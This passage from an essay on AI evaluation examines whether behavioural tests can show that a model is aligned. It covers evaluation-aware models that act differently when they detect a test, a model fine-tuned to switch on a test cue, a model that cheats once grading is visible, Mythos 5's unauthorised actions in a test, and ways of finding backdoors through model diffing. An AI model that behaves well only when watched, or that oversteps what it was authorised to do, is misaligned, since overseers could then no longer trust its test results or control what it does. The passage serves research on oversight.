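*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formulates this problem mathematically. It examines whether tests can establish that a system is *aligned*, meaning that it behaves as intended in every situation, including untested ones.

An *evaluation regime*, E, is a finite test procedure that determines which conversations the tester could see. An *evaluation signal*, Z, is anything the system receives that is correlated with being in the test, such as a standard opening phrase or the format of the questions. The signal need not be reliable. A system is *evaluation-aware* if its behaviour depends on such a signal, whether or not it otherwise recognises the test. Many writers use the term for any system that recognises the test, even if its behaviour stays the same.

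An *indistinguishability set* contains every hypothesis about the system that gives the same probabilities for the test data. For someone who runs only test sessions, all four parity machines belong to one such set. Live sessions would distinguish some of them, so the four are not behaviourally equivalent in the full sense.

Santos-Grueiro's theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester sees only a finite set of conversations.
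- The system's behaviour may depend on the evaluation signal.
- At least two hypotheses agree throughout the test but differ somewhere outside it.

No test within that regime can therefore distinguish those two hypotheses, and passing shows only that a system belongs to the set.

To prove this, we can write out the probability of a test transcript. Let oᵢ be the tester's i-th message, aᵢ the system's reply and hᵢ₋₁ the conversation up to that point. If π is the probability that the system gives a particular reply, then

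P(transcript) = Σ_z P(z | E) · Π_i [ P(oᵢ | hᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | hᵢ₋₁, oᵢ, z) ].

The sum runs over the signals that can occur in a test, and the product over the steps of the conversation. The two P factors describe the test and are the same for any system. Only π depends on the system, and we assume it has the same value under both hypotheses for every signal that occurs in a test. Every transcript is therefore equally likely under both hypotheses, so any method of scoring transcripts will pass the system equally often under either one.

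The argument here depends mostly on the third assumption. A test can't separate two hypotheses that agree throughout it, and Moore's larger machines are already examples of such rivals for systems that take no notice of testing. Evaluation awareness adds a different difficulty. With one of Moore's machines, a longer experiment would eventually reach the answer that differs. But when a system responds to signs that it is being evaluated, the tester may already have asked the question that gets a different answer in use, and repeating it under the same conditions would not help.

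In a simulation by Santos-Grueiro, an agent has to cross a grid of 100 squares, some containing deadly lava. Guardrails always line a bridge in the test layouts, but they are there only half the time in use. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path if it detects plenty of guardrails and a risky shortcut if it does not. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In use, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.4%. A tester would have underestimated the second agent's failure rate by a factor of about 6,000.

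#### How large the difference can be

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on the difference between test and use. Suppose that half of all sessions are tests, and let I be the *mutual information* between the signal and the kind of session, which measures how much the signal reveals. If the programme is the same in both settings, the frequency of any behaviour can differ between them by at most

√(2I).

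For example, if the only signal is a clue that indicates the kind of session correctly 60% of the time, I is about 0.020 and the limit is 20 percentage points. If the clue is right 51% of the time, the limit is 2 points. If the clue is always right, the formula gives no useful limit.

This is a good argument for making tests resemble ordinary use, but it gives little reassurance about rare failures. Even the 2-point limit allows a fault that never appears in tests but affects 1% of real sessions. The tester also can't measure I directly, because the system may respond to signs the tester hasn't noticed. And the limit doesn't apply if a test causes the program to change itself, because the program in use then differs from the one the tester started with.

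### A language model that learned to switch

To show that a real language model can behave like this, Santos-Grueiro gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, extra training on about 1,500 examples. Each combined a user's request with an opening instruction indicating either evaluation or ordinary deployment. The model had to reply with a label meaning "refuse" for evaluation and one meaning "comply" for deployment. These labels stood in for full answers, so the experiment produced no harmful text. On new requests with the same two opening instructions, the model chose the right label every time.

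Santos-Grueiro then reworded the opening instructions without changing their meaning. In 2,880 trials, the model gave the intended label only 459 times, or 15.9%.

| Reworded instruction indicates | Refuse | Comply | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Ordinary deployment | 501 | 1 | 938 |

The paper subtracts 15.9% from the original 100% and treats the gap of about 84 points as a measure of how much the result depends on the wording of the signal. This gap seems too high for evaluation instructions, because the 15.9% also includes the deployment trials. For evaluation instructions alone, the rate was 31.8% and the gap was 68 points. The paper also acknowledges that most of the failures came from replies with neither label.

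When the model did give a label, it refused in 959 of 960 cases, whatever the instruction indicated. It had apparently learned to respond to particular wording, and there was no sign that it had learned what an evaluation is. It therefore follows a fixed rule that responds to a sign of testing. A tester who sent the same request with each of the original instructions would discover the switch immediately, so it is a problem only for testers who always use the evaluation instruction.

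Santos-Grueiro uses the result to answer the objection that training favours simple rules and so would tend to exclude this kind of switch. The result does show that a small amount of ordinary training can produce one. But the training examples required a switch, so the experiment can't show how often training would produce one if a simpler rule fitted them equally well.

Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result and accepts that identification may be possible if the candidate programmes are simple enough, for instance if none of them can represent context. The paper does not present a pass as evidence of deception, and it describes tests as indispensable for assessing what systems can do. A score is valid for the conditions of the test, but extending it to all conditions is a mistake. Santos-Grueiro also notes that real signs of testing are likely to be subtler than an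 opening instruction that announces an evaluation.

### Evidence from current models

Large models can come to reason about tests without special training of this kind. *Metagaming* is reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised that goes beyond the scenario the task presents. OpenAI found that it became more common over part of the training that made its o3 model more capable, in games and tests of ability as well as tests of alignment. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

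The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) points out that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, which makes monitoring them in use more important. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

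thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. Such signs don't by themselves mean that a model behaves differently in tests. It can consider the possibility of a test and still act as it would otherwise. To see what could follow if behaviour did depend on it, imagine a system that breaks a rule half the time when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of test sessions and in no real ones, its failure rate will be 5% in tests and 50% in use. Testers would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in 60 independent sessions, so they would probably discover the fault, but they would underestimate its frequency by a factor of 10.

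To interpret a count of how often a model suspects a test, we need to know how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use, and what it does differently as a result. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and found that in 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test in a way that shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model recognised every test but behaved the same way regardless, which cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, its results would still be a good guide to ordinary use.

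#### Tests can make behaviour worse

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in similar real situations. The real situations came from anonymised records of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although models might be expected to behave better when they recognise a test.

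The models' written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The difference for each model is therefore at least 33.5 percentage points. The models were almost certainly responding to some difference between the two settings.

A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. An inference about the tester's purpose would explain this difference better than a reaction to a single sign. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the researchers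 did not assign these beliefs at random, and cases that invited the wrong guess may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking models even though it gave the wrong failure rates.

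Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes another experiment, in which signs of grading made behaviour worse. Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that encouraged cheating. On alignment tasks that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, this version behaved no worse than the regular model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it would do such things if the researchers added a notice that it would be graded and made the grader visible. An observer who tested it only without those signs would have missed the problem.

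#### How far to trust good results

It is similarly hard to tell why a newer model does better than an older one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from a greater tendency to notice the test, and repeating the same test can't show which, because both explanations predict good behaviour.

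Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A reassuring result is weak evidence of low risk if the same methods would probably have produced it even if the risk were higher.

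### Measuring the effect of testing

One response is to draw tests from ordinary use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue them from the same point. If a task involves software tools, a separate language model imitates the tools' replies, using recorded results and a snapshot of the files. This shows how often a model misbehaves on the kinds of work people give it. The tests contain fewer artificial cues than invented scenarios, but inconsistencies in the imitated replies can still reveal that the setting is artificial.

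Sampling from ordinary use also makes rare failures hard to find. By the 3/n formula, a fault that affects one session in 100,000 takes about 300,000 sessions to find. Replaying real tasks on a fresh copy of a self-modifying agent may not show how the working agent would handle them, because the copy may lack the memory and instructions that the working agent has built up.

Researchers can also compare test results with behaviour in use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The difference estimates the total effect of the test setting, including signs that nobody has identified. The estimate can be wrong if the two sets of tasks differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

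*Paired inputs* remove that weakness. The experimenter sends the same request twice, once with a sign of testing and once without it, and keeps everything else the same. Suppose the two results match in 460 of 500 pairs. In 30 of the remaining pairs, the system follows the rule only when the sign is present, and in the other 10 only when it is absent. The estimated effect of the sign is (30 − 10)/500, or 4 percentage points. If the sign had no effect, the 40 differing pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

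If two requests differ only in one sign of testing, a convincing difference between the answers shows that the sign changes the system's behaviour under those conditions. Finding no difference supports a narrower conclusion, because both requests are still tests and other signs they share could affect both answers equally. Each request should go to a separate fresh copy of the system, in case memory of the first affects the answer to the second.

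An experimenter can learn more by varying several signs of a test at once. Three signs, each present or absent, give eight versions of every request. If only one sign changes the program's behaviour, a simple rule is a plausible explanation. If several weak signs have a stronger effect together, it is more plausible, though still not certain, that the program is inferring that it is being tested.

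The *rank-based uniformity test*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, checks whether an endpoint serves the model its provider advertises. The observer sends ordinary-looking prompts that avoid a recognisable pattern, and needs an authentic copy of the advertised model to run as a reference.

For each prompt, the observer gets one answer from the endpoint and many from the reference model, gives every answer a numerical score, and finds where the endpoint's answer ranks among the others. If the two models are the same, each rank is equally likely (with 99 reference answers, there are 100 possible ranks), so the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. Over 100 prompts, for example, about 10 of the endpoint's answers should rank in the top tenth. If 25 did, this would be strong evidence of a difference, because that many would fall there by chance only about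 once in 77,000 trials. The test checks for unevenness across the whole range of ranks.

The test's prompts resemble ordinary ones, so it provides evidence about the answers that ordinary users receive. But API-TAIL found that such tests can lose power if the observer has to allow for a provider's undocumented settings. A pass shows only that the endpoint behaves like the reference model on prompts of that kind. If the reference model itself behaves differently when tested, an endpoint that serves the same model will pass. To use the method on an agent that has rewritten itself, the observer would need an authentic copy from before the change, which black-box access does not provide.

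## What logs, saved copies and access to internals add

An observer with only black-box access doesn't know when a system's rule changed, can't return to the earlier version and can't see what the system rewrote. Different records help overcome these limits, but some prove less than they seem to.

### The time of a change

Even if a log records only when the program changed, the observer can use it to divide the observations into periods with one rule each. Without the log, the observer has to consider every possible division, and there are about 166 million ways to divide a thousand observations into four periods.

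If a log shows that the parity machine changed between steps 4 and 5, the observer is left with 2⁹⁶ possible rules for the first period, because it never learned the answers to the other 96 numbers. For the second period, 2⁹⁷ rules remain possible. The observer can keep asking about the second rule, but it can gather no more evidence about the first because the machine no longer follows it.

The time of the last change also affects how much weight to give old successes. For a system that changed about once in 10,000 interactions, the rough bound on the chance that the next prediction would fail was 3.5% at best. If a complete log shows no change during the last 3,000 passes, the bound falls to 0.1%. A log that misses one change in ten still lowers the bound to about 1.1% by the same formula, because unlogged changes then come once in 100,000 interactions.

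A log can also show too many changes, as OpenAI's system fingerprints apparently did. An observer who mistook every new label for a new rule might split 3,000 passes into ten periods of 300. The bound for the latest period would then be 1%, even though the rule had never changed.

### Compulsory logs in the European Union

Under *Article 12* of the AI Act, high-risk AI systems in the European Union will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which a system could present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's legal compliance or intended purpose. A rewrite that the provider had planned for would therefore seem not to count, even if it reversed every answer. Providers must also keep the logs they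 control for at least six months.

The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. All of the Act's rules were originally due to apply by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the timetable, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national arrangements for assessing systems.

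Neither provision gives ordinary users access to the logs or makes providers keep old versions of a system.

### Logs that a system can alter

A log is good evidence only if the system it describes cannot alter it. Most AI agents write their logs to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). The paper recommends allowing only the software that runs the agent to write to the log, and using storage that either prevents or reveals changes to old entries.

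A common way to reveal tampering uses a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint H(x) that anyone can calculate from a piece of data x. In practice, nobody should be able to find two different pieces of data with the same hash. Alongside each entry eᵢ, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ).

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash depends on the one before, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An observer who saved yesterday's last hash where the program can't reach it can recalculate the chain today and check whether the entries up to then have changed. This check can't detect an entry that was false from the start, or a change to the program that nobody logged.

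### What a hash of the programme shows

Hashes can also show whether a programme's stored files have changed. Suppose an observer receives the hash of the parity machine's code after every step. If the machine overwrites its code when it receives 37, the hash changes between steps 4 and 5, so the observer can tell when the code changed.

The hash also distinguishes this machine from the equivalent one with fixed code and a bit of memory, which no experiment with inputs and outputs could do. In the fixed-code version, all hundred answers would reverse while the hash of the code stayed the same. An observer who saw both facts would know that the change was stored outside the code, but one who looked only at the hash would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

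A new hash shows that the files differ, but not how much the behaviour differs. If the machine switched from dividing by two to looking up the last digit, its hash would change even though its answers stayed the same. Flipping a single bit could reverse every answer. In both cases the new hash would look unrelated to the old one.

Two copies of a language model can behave identically even though almost every stored number differs. The units inside a layer can come in any order, as long as each unit's connections move with it. Ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders, each of which normally gives the saved copy a different hash. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) reordered and rescaled the units of a model with four billion weights without changing the function it computes.

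The size of the difference is more informative, but only with a baseline, because any training changes the weights. *SilentCall* (2026) compares each model trained to use software tools in hidden ways with one trained by the same recipe on only the harmless part of the data. It measures how far the distribution of values in each block of weights has moved from the original model's. At both model sizes tested, the distributions had moved further in the models with hidden behaviour, even after the same number of training steps.

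An observer of a self-modifying system would need a similar example of harmless modification, which may not exist. The measure also ignores the position of each weight, so randomly shuffling the weights within a block would probably ruin the model but leave the distribution unchanged.

### Experiments on a saved copy

A saved copy of the whole system lets the observer reset it, which makes Moore's multiple experiments possible. Suppose the observer has a copy of the parity machine from before step 1. The observer can distinguish the four explanations of what triggered the machine's change by questioning the copy, but not by asking the original more questions. Each row of this table begins with a freshly restored copy, and the entries are the predicted answers to the last question.

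| Questions | 37 is the trigger | Switches after fourth input | Switches after second odd number | 80 is the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37, 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 17, 15, 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 80 | yes | yes | yes | no |

If one of the four explanations is right, the first row is enough to identify 37, with only two questions.

The observer can also use the copy to test whether somebody changed the rule from outside. The observer disconnects a restored copy from any network, sends it the original four inputs and then asks about 4. If the copy answers no, the machine can make the change by itself. If the copy answers yes, the original change depended on something missing from the experiment, such as an outside edit or the time of day.

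A copy from after the change would be much less useful, because the parity machine never leaves the odd rule. Observers therefore have to save copies before they know which ones will matter, which can take a lot of storage. A model with 27 billion 16-bit weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so hourly copies would fill about 473 terabytes in a year. Saving a copy only when the hash changes would avoid most of that storage, unless the system updates its memory at every step.

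A series of copies can also show when a program changed if no record gives the date. Suppose the observer has a copy from each of the last 1,000 nights, and the oldest answers yes to 4 while the newest answers no. The observer tests the middle copy on 4, keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. Ten tests are enough to find the night of the change. This method assumes a single lasting change, since it would miss a rule that changed and changed back between two copies.

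No copy of a system includes everything that influences it. An agent may keep its memory on a remote server or take advice from other agents. In an incident that METR (2026) investigated, about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated shared a message board, and a copy of a single agent would not contain that board.

If the parity machine kept its one bit of memory on a remote server, restoring the old copy would not bring back the even rule. The copy would answer no for 4, and the observer might wrongly conclude that it was saved after the change. The observer can test for this problem by checking whether the restored copy reproduces the answers recorded around the time it was saved. A mismatch means something is missing, unless the answers are random, but a match doesn't rule out a missing part that had no effect on those answers.

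### Comparing versions of a language model

A full version history lets the observer compare the program directly before and after each change. With the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive, for example, a researcher can compare an agent's code with its parent's. For the parity machine, the comparison would show which bit or which lines of the table changed.

Two versions of a language model can differ in billions of numbers, and reading those numbers side by side reveals little. In *model diffing*, researchers compare the versions' weights, internal activity or outputs to try to work out what the difference means.

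#### Internal activity

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, known as its *activations*. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after extra training on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δⱼ = average over the texts of (hⱼ after − hⱼ before),

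where hⱼ is the list of activations for token j in the middle layer.

δ was often related to the extra training, even though the texts were not. The researchers translated δ into words. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations as it generated text, which pushed the text towards the subject of the training. When they did this to a model trained to express a love of cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response began by offering a "cozy cat coffee".

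They tried the method on 33 altered models. Most had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned to give bad advice or to play a guessing game. An AI agent based on GPT-5 had to work out what each model's training had been about, and another language model graded its answers. In the table below, a prompt is one message sent to both versions of the model.

| What the agent had | Found the broad subject | Found most of the details |
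|---|---|---|
| Comparison of activations, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Comparison of activations, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No comparison, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Even the agent without the comparison could query the earlier version, which an outside observer usually can't do. That agent's low score suggests that an old copy is not enough if the observer doesn't know which queries to try.

The best agent still missed the subject for three models and most of the details for about 70% of all the models. The method also depends on narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for finding only the broad subject. The general training that turns a model into a chatbot left little or no trace. An agent that retrained its model to fix one complaint, as in Irregular's tests, might therefore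 leave a readable trace, but one that trained its model on a wide mix of its past work probably would not.

#### Outputs

Comparing outputs can work better when the narrow training data is mixed with unrelated text. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) also run both versions on ordinary text. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then count how often each token appears in these lists. This found more relevant words than the activation method at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as narrow data.

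The researchers also tested a model whose makers had given it 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, then trained it to hide them. One belief was that graders prefer recipes containing chocolate, and "chocolate" appeared near the top of the list. The list contained words related to at least a third of the beliefs, so it may have missed up to two thirds. Another belief was that graders like colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared only when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text.

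The method needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, but no access to the model's internals. Providers that return log-probabilities usually give them only for the few most likely tokens.

#### Weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared all three approaches on models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret cue. One model, for example, worked whales into its answers whenever it saw a particular string of characters. For the weights, they calculated

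ΔW = W after − W before

for the matrices through which each layer passes on its results. They then found the directions in which ΔW has the strongest effect and translated those into words.

In 11 of 12 tests, the best version of this method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten of about 72,600. The exception was a model trained to criticise one public figure, where the first such word ranked twentieth. None of the methods worked on every model. Some changes showed up in the weights but hardly at all in activations or outputs, and others did the reverse, so Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of comparison.

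The 11 successes overstate what an auditor could do, because the researchers knew which words to look for. Backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the training data, and a smaller share might make a backdoor harder to find. In one case, a control model without a backdoor produced the same warning signs. The control had learned to refuse harmful requests, while the backdoored model had learned to comply when the cue was present, and words about refusal ranked equally high for both.

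A related method searched for the cue. It ranked a word from the cue first or second for four of six models, but it also ranked such words highly for the controls. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to detect a word, and the observer still has to send the word to see what the model does. But testing ten candidates is much easier than searching a whole vocabulary.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which compares models of different designs, similarly describes its method as a first step that other tests must follow. *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, found that AI agents could not make full use of the evidence that tools turned up. It also found that results from models trained in one way often did not hold for models trained in another.

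### Rice's theorem

Even complete, readable code doesn't always show what a programme will do. In 1951, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide from code whether a programme's behaviour has a given property, unless all programmes have the property or none do.

More precisely, let φₑ be the function that programme e computes, which is undefined for any input on which e never finishes. Let P be a set containing some, but not all, of the functions that programmes can compute. Then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every e, whether φₑ belongs to P.

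The parity machine shows why. Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given programme answers all the numbers from 0 to 99 by the even rule. For any programme Q, we could write a new programme that runs Q and then answers by the even rule. The new programme follows the even rule if Q finishes and never answers otherwise, so the algorithm could be used to decide whether Q finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every Q. A similar construction works for any other property the theorem covers.

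The theorem applies only to properties that behaviourally equivalent programmes share, so it doesn't cover whether a programme overwrites its own code. One version of the parity machine does this and an equivalent version doesn't. Still, no algorithm can decide whether every programme overwrites itself, because a programme could run Q and overwrite itself only if Q finishes.

People can still verify particular programmes. Rice ruled out a single method that works for every programme, but a method may handle many programmes correctly and answer "don't know" for the rest. The parity machine has two states and a hundred inputs, so anyone with its tables can check all 200 cases and prove that only the input 37 changes the rule and that the change is permanent. Engineers can also write a programme together with a proof that a computer can check. They could require a self-modifying system to supply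 such a proof before every rewrite, much as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must prove that a rewrite will help.

The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited storage. A language model with fixed weights and a limit on input length is a finite system, so in principle an algorithm could try every input. But with 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs of 1,000 tokens. Verifying such a model would require an argument from its weights that is much shorter than checking every input, and weights lack the names and comments that help people reason about ordinary code.
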